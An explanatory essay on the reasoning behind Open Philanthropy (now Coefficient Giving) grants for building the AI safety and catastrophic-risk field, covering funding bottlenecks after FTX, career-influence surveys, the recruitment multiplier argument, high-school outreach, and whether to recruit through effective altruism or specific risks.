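# Open Philanthropy's reasoning for field-building grants on catastrophic risk

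## Deciding what is scarce: money, people or grantmakers' time

Coefficient Giving is an American philanthropic funder and adviser that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures is still its largest funding partner. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, farm animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, which are risks of severe harm to people worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI.

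Coefficient Giving's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team tries to increase the number of people working to prevent such catastrophes and to help them do it well. It funds capacity-building, also called field-building, which means bringing people into a field, training them and connecting them with each other. Other teams fund direct work, which is research, policy or engineering meant to reduce a risk itself.

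The program grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Its official name used to be Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism), and Claire Zabel (2022) called it the Longtermist EA Movement-Building team. Zabel took it over in early 2019 from Nick Beckstead, who had been running it part-time. Eli Rose directs it today, and Asya Bergal (2026), one of its grantmakers, describes it as mostly focused on AI.

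Its largest grantees include MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers under experienced mentors; the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the main effective altruism conferences; Constellation, a Berkeley research center that houses AI safety organizations and fellowships; BlueDot Impact, which runs courses; the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours; and university student groups. Some started very small. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, recalls a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS. He says its first cohort had five fellows and it now takes several cohorts of around 100 a year.

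The program's own giving grew roughly ninefold between 2019 and 2025. Zabel reports that it committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. According to Bergal, it gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its 11 staff now make up a third of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers on AI.

A field-building grant is meant to lower risk through a chain of causes. The grant pays for a course, fellowship or event, some attendees change career to do direct work, and that work lowers the risk. An evaluator can test the links separately. Surveys of how people came to their present jobs help test whether the course led to the career change. The choice of message, effective altruism in general or one specific risk, affects who changes career and what work they do. The evaluator can estimate what would have happened without the money to test whether the grant caused any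 of these changes, and can calculate the cost per career change to judge whether the price was reasonable. For the link from direct work to lower risk, the evaluator relies largely on the judgment of the program's staff and advisers about which work is promising.

All of this presupposes that people are what the field lacks.

### The binding constraint

Economists call the input that limits output the binding constraint. If a field has money for ten research posts but only four suitable candidates, it can fill only four posts. Funding an eleventh post would add no researchers, while finding a fifth candidate would add one. A funder who wants more research should therefore increase whichever is smaller, the number of funded posts or the number of suitable candidates.

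The formula simplifies how real fields work. Money can produce candidates, through higher salaries, scholarships or training, and somebody has to decide which posts to fund. Grantmakers' time is therefore an input too, and a field with plenty of money and talent can still stall if nobody has time to read the proposals.

In 2022, Zabel thought people were scarcer than money. In her experience, most longtermist projects lacked committed people who suited the work, while there was "a lot of funding to direct" and too few grantmakers to direct it. Her team had begun to spend less time checking whether familiar grantees deserved funding and more time creating new opportunities, and to judge some grants by the hours of skilled labor they used as well as by the dollars. She also thought more donors would come forward if they saw clearer gaps to fill.

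The evidence for this was mostly Zabel's impressions from inside the field, which she gave without supporting data. She reported that jobs at EA organizations had become easier to get than a few years earlier and that employers competed hard for the most promising-looking hires, though she added that there were "still many more applicants than jobs". Her post also advertised several openings on her team. The diagnosis may still be right, but it was the judgment of a funder whose work is to supply people, and it depended on money staying plentiful.

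### What the collapse of FTX changed

Money did not stay plentiful for long. The founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had set up a foundation that quickly became a major funder of longtermist organizations, but the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Karnofsky (2022), then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, explained its response in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. Projects that had relied on FTX would now seek funding from Open Philanthropy. Its own capital had fallen over the year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, and the number of longtermist projects kept rising. It would therefore have to raise its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it would still make a grant. It paused most new longtermist commitments, including those of the capacity-building program, until it knew how much to raise the bar.

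Readers immediately disagreed about what the shock implied. One commenter, Jakob, pointed out that Open Philanthropy had long said it was limited by a lack of good, ready projects, and that it could now choose among projects that trusted people had vetted and that had already started. On that view, the return to an extra dollar had just gone up, so Open Philanthropy should spend faster. James Ozden answered that FTX had vetted those projects when money was abundant, so winning a grant then did not show that they would clear a higher bar.

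Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, described how Open Philanthropy set its new bar for longtermist grants. Team leads ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months by asking which of any two they would choose if they could make only one. Karnofsky merged the rankings, divided the list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding each tier along with all those above it. He compared those totals with a yearly budget that would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years. At a real return of 5 percent, spending 8 percent of the starting capital each year exhausts it in about 20 years, and spending 5.5 percent does so in about 50. Open Philanthropy would fund grants in the top four tiers, and would fund those in tier five on conditions, one of which was that they not take too long to investigate.

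About 40 percent of the value of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking in those 18 months would have reached the top four tiers, and about 70 percent would have reached the top five. Karnofsky considered 55 percent a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have passed. He did not think the rest had been bad grants, and he expected total longtermist funding to hold steady or rise.

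Money had become scarce again at the margin, though it had not run out. In the example above, the number of funded posts had dropped toward the number of candidates, and in places below it, so a sound, staffed project that was already running could still fail to find a funder. Earlier that same year, Zabel had named people as the scarce input.

### The diagnosis in 2026

Four years later, funding has returned in larger amounts. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a Coefficient Giving update from about September 2026, puts the organization's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

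In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) argued in May that the scarce input was now the staff who find, check and shape grants. Luke Muehlhauser manages grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, which he expected to place around $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures during the year, and more from dozens of other funders it advises. He thought a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and might move more than $100 million. When a hiring round closes one person short, he wrote, that money usually stays in an account for another year.

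His explanation is that some grants take much more labor than others. Answering a proposal or renewing a proven grantee is fairly quick. Creating an organization takes far longer per dollar, because the grantmaker has to identify the gap, recruit a founder and help the founder start. Coefficient Giving has been moving toward this slower work, often called active grantmaking, and in January 2026 it closed an open call for AI governance proposals to free staff for it. Muehlhauser names founders as another bottleneck, but thinks grantmakers can ease it by searching longer. One such search is *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's call for people to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives.

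Some outside figures fit his account. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, guessed that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants. If they split $1 billion a year, each would have $17 million to $33 million to grant. He stressed that the estimate took him 20 minutes and deserved little confidence. More usefully, he reported from experience that proposals which plausibly cleared the bar were rejected or waited too long because nobody had time to assess them. By its own numbers, the capacity-building program had four people when it gave $60 million and 11 when it gave $150 million, or roughly $15 million per person both times. The ratio would stay steady if staff time limited the giving, but also if the funder simply hired in proportion to its budget.

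However, grantmakers can spend fewer hours per dollar. During 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations, so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, and it began to make much larger grants. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to found an institute. Changes like these ease a shortage of grantmakers without new hires. Coefficient Giving still says that staff time is its main constraint, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

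Much more money may follow. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in the autumn of 2026. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. Many of its founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism (The New Indian Express, *From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026), so AI safety will probably receive some of this money. Berger projected in a September interview, cited in Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That sum covers all charitable causes and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI completing their listings. Muehlhauser estimates that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars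 into AI safety and governance specifically over the next several years.

If even a fraction of this arrives, money will be the least scarce of the three inputs. But donors whose wealth is in AI companies could lose it together, and their grantees could suddenly lose their funding, as FTX's did. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that established funders such as Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. One person Chen consulted relayed an AI model's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher.

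### Rejected applicants and unfunded organizations

The best case against Muehlhauser's claim that staff are scarce is in the comments under his post, which point out that Coefficient Giving turns many applicants away. Muehlhauser had written that it extended the deadline for its latest round because too few people had applied, but a commenter later posted the rejection email from that round, which mentioned more than 1,500 applications. Others described a familiar pattern in which an organization pleads for help, able people spend hours on applications, and the organization takes almost none of them. Training programs are selective too, with MATS admitting 4 to 7 percent of applicants.

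The other half of the objection is about money. One commenter named five organizations, including MATS and the AI evaluator METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, hires people for a month or two to give millions to groups like these based on fairly simple judgments. He argued that if this method works, Coefficient Giving could copy it, and if it doesn't, the smaller fund should stop.

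Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organization might still be short of money. It may want funders other than Coefficient Giving, whose money is the easiest to get. It may have uses for the money that would do some good but fall below the funding bar. Its needs may have grown since the last investigation, or it may be waiting for the next one. Only the last two reasons come from a lack of grantmakers' time, and he did not estimate how often each of the four applies.

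He wrote that senior and specialist roles mostly require several years of experience, but that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people without it. Several generalists had joined his team straight from university or graduate school and had directed large sums within 18 months. He didn't have enough experienced managers to take on more such people, and he would rather leave a post empty than fill it with someone below the bar for the role. A commenter replied that he should then hire managers. Hazell agreed that senior people are the bigger bottleneck, and added that many bright and motivated candidates lack some of the traits the work needs.

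Both sides understate how hard it is to tell whether the hiring bar is too high. By Muehlhauser's lower figure, a recruit half as productive as expected would still place $15 million in a year. Leaving the post empty is better only if supervising that recruit would keep a manager from making more than $15 million in other grants, or if the recruit would fund harmful projects. However, an empty post does less harm than the $15 million figure suggests, because the money is still available the following year. The field does lose time, which Coefficient Giving values highly because new organizations take years to build and it thinks transformative AI may be close. Zabel's experience supports the critics. In 2022, she listed among her mistakes that she had hired too slowly, and that she should have accepted somewhat less certainty that a candidate would fit and been more willing to part ways with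 hires.

Another commenter raised what is probably the central question, whether active grantmaking reliably produces good organizations that would not otherwise exist. Where money is plentiful and strong proposals are few, extra grantmakers have little to assess, so hiring them makes sense only if it does. The commenter had not seen strong enough evidence that it does. Muehlhauser reports strong success so far, but Hazell says that many of the most impressive cases are too sensitive to publish. The public examples from 2026 are too recent to have results, so outsiders have to take this part of the argument on trust.

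The two sides are partly talking about different shortages. One hiring round drew more than 1,500 applications, so applicants aren't scarce, but people with particular skills may be. The rejection email listed what set candidates apart, which was real prior contact with AI safety or biosecurity, an ability to spot neglected projects, and careful reasoning under uncertainty. A capacity-building grant that only attracts more interest adds applicants without making posts easier to fill. One that gives people those skills, or brings in someone who has already managed a team or founded an organization, can fill a post that would otherwise stay empty. Student groups may take years to supply managers, although Muehlhauser's early hires suggest that they can supply junior grantmakers much sooner.

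## Deciding whether programs change careers: the multiplier argument and the surveys

A course or conference does little for a field short of skilled people unless somebody does different work afterwards. Bergal argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that people often do. She also thinks that many recent hires at AI safety organizations would do more good by founding a capacity-building organization or joining one early. Her case combines arithmetic, two surveys and some career histories.

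### The multiplier argument

Bergal compares doing a little direct work with using the same time to get an equally talented friend into direct work for life. The only figure she gives is that success would almost double a person's lifetime impact. In a 30-year career, for example, someone who does direct work throughout contributes 30 years. Someone who spends one year recruiting and succeeds contributes 29 years personally and 30 through the friend, or 59 in total. If the friend joins with probability p, the expected total is 29 + 30p, which is more than 30 whenever p is above 1 in 30, so even a small chance of success justifies the attempt.

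This assumes that the friend is as able as the recruiter, stays for a whole career and would not have joined anyway. Suppose instead that recruits do half as much useful work and stay for ten years, and that half of them would have joined anyway. Each apparent success is then worth 2.5 years on average (10 × ½ × ½), so the recruiter needs a 40 percent chance of one to justify the year. These numbers are invented, but they show how much less favorable assumptions can raise the required success rate, here by a factor of 12.

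The test is harder to pass for people who recruit full time. One ideal recruit nearly doubles the output of someone who spends one year of a 30-year career recruiting, but only replaces the direct work of someone who recruits for all 30. On the weaker assumptions, a full-time recruiter would need 12 recruits over a career to make up for the direct work they gave up, and an organization with five staff would need two a year. The most persuadable people probably join first, so later recruits may take more effort. But an organization can reach far more people than one person talking to friends.

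Direct work also attracts people. Zabel wrote in 2022 that good research could do this as effectively as dedicated recruiting, because a new idea or organization creates roles for others and makes progress look possible. Bergal acknowledges that direct work has such benefits and says she can't rigorously compare the two. She put her claim about recent hires to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety lab Redwood Research. He didn't know how many of them could do what she proposed, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that people undervalue capacity-building, and wanted those in direct work to spend more time on it. His suggestion is easier to justify than Bergal's, since a researcher who mentors for a few hours a week gives up little research.

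### The 2020 survey

Bergal considers the possibility that people choose careers too chaotically for anyone to influence them reliably. Her team had been collecting evidence on this since 2020. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose describes a survey he and Zabel ran in autumn 2020 to learn which efforts had helped people into longtermist work.

Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to fill out a questionnaire that probably took most respondents around three hours, and offered each person a $200 payment or donation. About 90 percent (217 people) replied. Advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity had nominated people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. One guideline was whether the adviser would forgo a $150,000 donation to keep the person in the field. Rose and Zabel mainly wanted people whose promise had become apparent since mid-2017, so that the answers would reflect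 recent programs, but Rose thinks most of the effects they recorded dated from 2015 to 2018.

Advisers also weighted each respondent by the expected value of their career, so that someone with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with weights of 50. One adviser scored all 217 respondents, in most cases without specific knowledge of the person. Other advisers corrected the scores where they disagreed, and Open Philanthropy averaged the results. Rose stressed that the weights were guesses. When he left out roughly the bottom 30 percent of respondents, whose weights were the least certain, the main findings barely changed.

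Without a list to choose from, respondents first described what had most increased the good they expected to do compared with peers of similar ability and background, and picked the four most important factors. They then rated 34 organizations, bodies of writing and meeting places that Open Philanthropy had selected. Open Philanthropy converted "slightly helped", "helped" and "helped a lot" into 1, 3 and 10 points, and subtracted the same amounts for hindrance. Respondents could use each of the strongest ratings only three times. Finally, they named the three items on the list that had helped them most.

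Respondents gave 867 answers to the open-ended question. Between 45 and 50 percent were clearly about effective altruism or related ideas, and the rest included things like a supportive family or an open-minded temperament. Respondents knew what the survey was about, which may have made them more likely to think of effective altruism.

Among the 34 listed items, organizations accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the reported impact, writings for 20 to 30 percent, and groups and discussion forums for 10 to 20 percent. With the open question, Rose could also count direct contact with particular people. There, organizations accounted for about 40 percent, individuals for 30 percent, writings for 15 percent, and groups for 10 percent. Some individuals, by giving advice or making introductions, had helped respondents as much as entire organizations had.

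Rose and Zabel had thought a few efforts might matter more than 100 times as much as the others, but the highest-scoring item received only about 40 times as many points as the lowest. No item received more than 10 percent of the total. However, the scale compresses differences, because something that redirected a person's entire career could earn only ten times as many points from that person as something that slightly helped. The scores also don't account for what each item cost, so a funder can't tell from them where an extra dollar would do the most.

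Of the 34 items, respondents named local effective altruism groups, including student groups, most often by far when Open Philanthropy asked them to list their main influences without prompting. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, broke down the impact of 66 local and university groups and found it very concentrated:

| Groups | Share of points, unweighted | Share of points, weighted by career value |
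|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at 15 top-ranked universities | 56% | 61% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard only | 44% | 53% |

Rose saw an opportunity outside the four leading universities, and suggested that groups at places like Princeton and MIT might have had room to achieve much more. A funder might instead conclude that it should concentrate on a few elite universities, but the leading four had older groups, which had had longer to influence people, and some respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. The choice of respondents may matter even more. According to Rose, 61 percent had studied at one of the 15 top-ranked universities. Since the advisers nominated people they knew, groups whose members were already in the advisers' circles had an advantage.

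The career weights also depend on a judgment about which work does good. The weights raised OpenAI's score considerably, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Some people in the field would count a job there as a harm. One commenter on Bergal's essay argued that capacity-building had probably done more harm than good if it gets credit for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Another replied that anyone who counts harms so broadly must also credit capacity-building with the whole movement that takes AI risk seriously. Bergal judges the overall record to be very positive, even after counting the damage done by FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, but does not set out the argument in detail.

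The evidence on individual programs is more encouraging. A commenter cited a MATS analysis in which 49 percent of alumni were working or interning on alignment or control, 29 percent were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4 percent were working on making AI more capable. Someone at MATS later commented that alumni held eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, a less favorable ratio than the earlier figures imply.

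### The 2023 survey and the missing attendees

The program repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people, including staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and capacity-building organizations, and some promising people early in their careers. Bergal reports that 60 percent, again without a list to choose from, named at least one program or organization her team was funding among their top four influences. Respondents named university groups most often (25 percent), followed by 80,000 Hours (20 percent) and the main effective altruism conferences (12 percent). The most-cited author was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, at 11 percent.

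Bergal warns that these answers mostly concern the years 2020 to 2022. Her team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organizations, which would tend to bias the results in favor of such organizations. Respondents may also have thought of the program's grantees because the program ran the survey. She says her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

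More seriously, both surveys sampled people who were already in the field or likely to enter it. The multiplier argument depends on the proportion of attendees who change career, but the surveys give the proportion of successful people who attended. For example, 82 respondents in 2023 named a university group. That would be about 4 percent of participants if 2,000 students had passed through those groups, but 0.2 percent if 40,000 had. Rose called the 2020 data mainly "data about success stories" and expected it to reveal little about people the programs had put off, since few of them would have been among his respondents.

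Neither survey had a comparison group of similar people who never encountered the programs. Respondents had to imagine how their lives would have gone without the programs, which is difficult even for someone trying to be honest. In a sample of 50 people from the 2020 survey, Rose found that about 20 percent gave inconsistent answers. They left an influence out when naming their top factors, but later ranked it above one they had named when they saw it on the list.

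The wording of the question also changed the rankings. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents chose from a list, but 13th or 15th when they answered freely. Respondents may have been crediting it for the other organizations it funded, and it could see who gave each answer. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore its ranking. Local and student groups ranked first or joint first in free answers, but fourth or seventh when respondents chose from the list. Rose suspected that respondents given a list might report whether they liked an organization instead of whether it had helped. But a list can also remind people of real help they had forgotten, so he recommended giving all four of his measures equal weight.

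The surveys weaken the idea that careers are too chaotic to influence. A quarter of respondents named the same kind of student group without prompting, which would be surprising if chance encounters and private circumstances explained nearly everything. But people who were already heading for the field may have passed through the same programs anyway. Zabel treated the 2020 results and some unpublished analysis as one reason to spend less time evaluating familiar grantees. The survey alone would have been a weak basis for that decision, but she also had several years of contact with those grantees and the grantees' own figures.

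### Two careers

Bergal also asked people whose work she considers valuable how they had come to do it. She says she selected the stories "to some extent" to illustrate the kind of data her team sees, so the stories can show how a program might change a career but not how often this happens.

Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance. He had read about AI safety as a teenager, attended a rationality summer camp and joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but still found the subject rather strange and vague. In his second year, an adviser at 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could explore AI safety without committing his life to it, and put him in touch with people in the field, some of whom he already knew but had not thought to approach. After graduating, he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead did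 a year of AI safety internships, which led to a job at Anthropic.

Marius Hobbhahn was much further into AI safety when he joined a program. Someone had given him a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, and he studied machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. A 2022 grant let him start research on the side. At MATS in early 2023, he developed a research agenda and found colleagues for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. He says Apollo would not exist without MATS, so by his account the program changed what he did in a field he had already chosen.

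In the multiplier argument, redirecting someone from finance could add a whole career of direct work, whereas speeding up someone who would have entered the field anyway adds only the time saved. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thought that being around people at Oxford who took AI safety seriously had sped her up by perhaps six months. A survey that records both kinds of case as a top-four influence would count them equally, although redirecting a 30-year career could be worth 60 times as much as a six-month speed-up.

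### Reaching people earlier

An early career change affects more years of work. If people work until 65, someone who switches at 20 has 45 years left, compared with 15 for someone who switches at 50. Students can also still choose a relevant degree, while an older recruit may have to retrain.

Respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at a median age of 20, and 27 percent had heard of them by 18. When asked what age would have been best for them, they answered about 16 on average, and many wished they had known of the ideas before choosing what to study. Rose pointed out that people may remember their younger selves as more receptive than they were, or may want to seem as if they had always been sympathetic. He still took the answers as meaningful support for outreach in high schools. But the respondents were people who eventually came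 to accept the ideas, so their answers are weak evidence of how an average 16-year-old would respond.

The value of those extra years depends on when AI overtakes human researchers. A commenter on Bergal's essay, who expected AI to surpass top human experts by 2028, guessed that half of the people starting in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with the best AI systems at research, so he would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment. Another commenter replied that most of the value of AI safety work comes from helping people understand the situation and respond to it. The first commenter agreed that his argument applied much less to policy and communications.

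Bergal's own answer was that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, so most capacity-building still looks good even if little time remains. The multiplier argument then depends heavily on how soon recruits become useful. Suppose that only the next three years matter and that a recruiter spends the first of them winning someone over. If the recruit can contribute immediately, each success adds two years of work, and a 50 percent chance of success is enough to break even. If the recruit first needs a year of training, each success adds only one year, and the recruiter must succeed every time to break even. Programs that bring in several people per staff member each year could still come out ahead, but one person persuading one friend could at best break even.

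She based the one-year figure on experience, not data. The 2020 survey suggested a longer delay, typically two to four years, between a person first hearing of the ideas and coming to the advisers' attention. The two figures measure different intervals, since people can hear about a subject long before they engage with it and can do useful work before anyone senior notices. Training programs have also multiplied since then. Bergal conceded that the objection has some force for high-school students, although another commenter said that even they sometimes contribute within a year.

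### What became of the high-school plan

Open Philanthropy acted on the survey's findings about age. In a call for outreach proposals, it noted that 10 percent of the answers about how to attract people like the respondents had suggested starting younger, particularly in high school. *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, an essay that drew partly on Zabel's ideas, argued that others had become too pessimistic about high-school outreach after some failed attempts, and that it might be competitive with outreach to undergraduates. In March 2022, Zabel expected her team to spend more time on high-school students over the next few years.

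The most money went to the Atlas Fellowship, which offered talented high-school students scholarships and an 11-day summer program near Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave it $5 million in March 2022 and $1.8 million that December, and Good Ventures lists a further $2 million in April 2023. FTX's Future Fund gave another $5 million, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* page. Good Ventures also lists $700,000 over two years for SPARC, a reasoning camp for high-school students, and Open Philanthropy gave $4,715,000 to ESPR, a similar European program for ages 16 to 20.

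Most of this support ended within about two and a half years. The Atlas Fellowship closed in November 2023, after running programs for 111 fellows in its first year. In its *November 2023 Update*, a co-founder explained that funders were unlikely to support the growth he had planned and that the program had been less successful than he had hoped. He and other staff also thought they would do more good by working directly on AI safety, because AI was advancing so quickly. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy made a $180,000 "exit grant" to SPARC and another, of $582,000, to FABRIC, the organization behind ESPR. It expected the FABRIC grant to cover about a year of operations. It announced both grants without giving a reason. ESPR continued and scheduled another camp for August 2025.

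These closures are weak evidence against reaching people young. Someone who attended Atlas at 17 in 2022 would only be about 21 in 2026, and losing FTX's money would have hurt even a good program. Six of the 329 respondents in the 2023 survey named Atlas as a top influence, but some of them may have been staff. While teaching at Atlas, the video host Aric Floyd, one of Bergal's interviewees, met the colleague who later hired him. Bergal's 2026 list of projects she would like to see includes retreats for university students and programs for mid-career professionals, but nothing specifically for high schools.

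## Deciding what to recruit for: effective altruism or a specific risk

Many of the groups and conferences that respondents credited in the program's surveys promoted effective altruism in general. A recruiter who mainly wants more people working on AI risk could talk about AI risk from the start. This approach might attract different people, who might react differently if the field's priorities changed.

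A recruiter can lead with the principles of effective altruism, with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects), or with a single field such as AI safety. In *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, Zachary Robinson (2024), who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), lists four principles: saving more lives matters more than saving fewer, help should go to those who need it most even if they are distant or unlike us, limited resources force choices, and people should look for the truth instead of defending their own ideas. Someone could accept all four and spend a career on malaria. To conclude that they should work on AI risk, newcomers have often also had to accept longtermism and a forecast about technology.

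The existential-risk message leaves out most of the moral argument. Newcomers have to believe that a catastrophe could come soon and that work today could make it less likely, but they don't need unusual values to want to prevent it. Recruiting for a single field can require even less agreement. Vanessa, an AI safety researcher who commented on this debate, said she would take on talented people who simply found the mathematics interesting.

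### Zabel's case for leading with the risk

Zabel (2023) argued in *EA and Longtermism* that recruiters who prioritize existential risk should talk more about that risk and less about effective altruism and longtermism. She wrote the essay as a retreat memo in July 2022 and published it in June 2023, presenting it as her own hypothesis rather than Open Philanthropy's position.

Zabel's central claim was that the decision to do this work no longer depended on either philosophy. In an invented example, a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive today means an expected loss of 400 million people, which is alarming even to someone who gives no weight to future generations. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 people, and the case for making the risk a top priority depends much more on the future generations who would never exist. Zabel thought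 the risk had come to seem much nearer over the previous decade, because AI had advanced, more credible people were warning about it, and COVID-19 had made engineered pandemics easier to imagine. By 2023 she considered the progress in AI the most important of these changes.

She also worried that the older messages put off capable people who found them too philosophical or utilitarian, or who didn't see themselves as do-gooders. She had seen only "hints" of this, but she also had indirect evidence that people with no interest in effective altruism produce much of the value in global health and farm animal welfare. She therefore expected such people to help reduce existential risk too. She suspected that she and her colleagues overrated the message that had worked on them, partly because it brought in people whose company they enjoyed.

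To test for this bias, she asked what her colleagues would do if they woke up with no memory of how they had recruited people and then learned that a catastrophe might be close. She doubted they would start with effective altruism. This "reversal test" is a reasonable check on habit, but the colleagues would also have forgotten which recruiting methods had worked.

She also made an argument about honesty, saying it felt "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism while being fairly confident that they would end up in one particular area. CEA's introductory course, as Robinson described it in 2024, follows roughly this path. The first three weeks use examples from global health and animal welfare, the next three cover longtermism and risks from AI, and the final weeks encourage participants to think for themselves. Robinson's post openly explained that most of CEA's money came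 from Zabel's program and that AI safety got more attention than other causes, but a first-year student may not have read it.

However, JBentham, a commenter on Zabel's essay, pointed out that her alternative could also be dishonest if recruiters used arguments they didn't find the most compelling themselves. Recruiters can avoid both problems by telling people what they believe and where they hope their recruits will go.

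Zabel wanted a medium-sized shift of effort away from recruiting through effective altruism for a few years. She still wanted effective altruism to stay strong and expected it to keep appealing to "lots of great people". She favored new courses, events and groups about existential risk, but was unsure about building an "Existential Risk Forum" or other rivals to shared infrastructure, because people benefit from using the same infrastructure.

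### What recruits might lack without the philosophy

The best counterargument Zabel could think of was that the existential-risk message alone had drawn in relatively few of the people she knew who worked full time on AI or biosecurity, though she thought this was less true by 2023. A surprisingly large share had come through effective altruism, and many others through the rationality community, a network of people interested in reasoning well.

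That record is hard to interpret because most recruiters had been promoting effective altruism. If promoting it had taken 90 percent of the effort and produced 80 percent of the recruits, for example, the remaining effort would have produced more than twice as many recruits per hour. Zabel allowed for this imbalance and still found the share from effective altruism higher than she expected, but she gave no figures for the effort or the recruits.

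Several commenters worried about committing to one cause. OllieBase suggested that if the movement had stopped teaching its general method in the early 2010s and simply told people that some charities were extremely effective, it might have taken much longer to notice the risk from AI. Jelle Donders added that effective altruists will work on existential risk for as long as it seems a top priority, whereas people who joined only to reduce that risk have less reason to move if something else becomes more important.

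Zabel thought transformative technology was unlikely to stop looking like a plausible and urgent concern. That may be right, but the most important problem could still change within AI. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, wants more people to work on areas such as the welfare of AI systems and the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power. He says AI safety has MATS and other fellowships to train people, but many of these areas have almost nothing comparable. Someone who joined to keep AI under human control might have little interest in whether AI systems can suffer. Zabel could imagine the two goals conflicting, and agreed that, other things being equal, recruits without effective altruist values would be less helpful from an effective altruist perspective, but she didn't think this outweighed her other arguments.

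Another worry was that people recruited to work on a specific risk would be less committed. NickLaing predicted that many people would agree with warnings about extinction but that few would devote their lives to preventing it without a deeper philosophy. He also suggested trying the approach to find out. Vanessa, however, made reducing AI risk her life's mission without being a longtermist, and was unsure whether she was an effective altruist. But a friend of Robinson's spent years trying and failing to interest him in AI safety without mentioning effective altruism. Robinson took it seriously only after joining Open Philanthropy, where he spent many hours talking to people who shared his values but disagreed about priorities. He acknowledges that other people may reject abstract principles and respond to a specific cause.

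MacAskill reports that effective altruists tend to have far more impact in AI safety than other people. He says many of his examples are too sensitive to publish, and instead quotes a list of prominent people who have posted or commented on the movement's forum. The list leaves out effective altruists who achieved little, and many of the people on it started when there were few other ways into the field.

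In a 2026 essay, Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, calls the effort to build a professional AI safety field without the philosophy of effective altruism "an emphatically worthwhile experiment". But he worries that well-defined research jobs won't attract people who want to work out for themselves what matters, and he thinks the field needs such people to find better ideas. One commenter replied that the effective altruism community has also become less open. People who don't work on AI now get less out of its conferences and are less likely to join, although they may be best placed to notice when the community is wrong about AI. If so, recruiting through effective altruism protects against a mistaken priority only as long as the community keeps people who disagree.

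Other critics thought Zabel's proposal was still too broad. DavidNash said that specific fields interest more people than existential risk does, especially senior professionals in AI or biology. Arepo objected that the term "existential risk" is misleading. In Arepo's view, recruiters warn people that they and everyone they love might die, but then direct them almost entirely toward AI and the very worst pandemics rather than nuclear war or other disasters that might kill 90 percent of people. Zabel agreed that some recruiting should be for single fields, but thought a broader label still helped explain the ideas those fields share.

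### Barnes on catastrophe and extinction

By late 2023, several organizations had started talking about global catastrophic risk instead of longtermism, and Zabel's program had changed its name to match. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, was "mildly against" this shift. He agreed it would probably attract more people and money, but guessed that the motive was almost entirely public relations.

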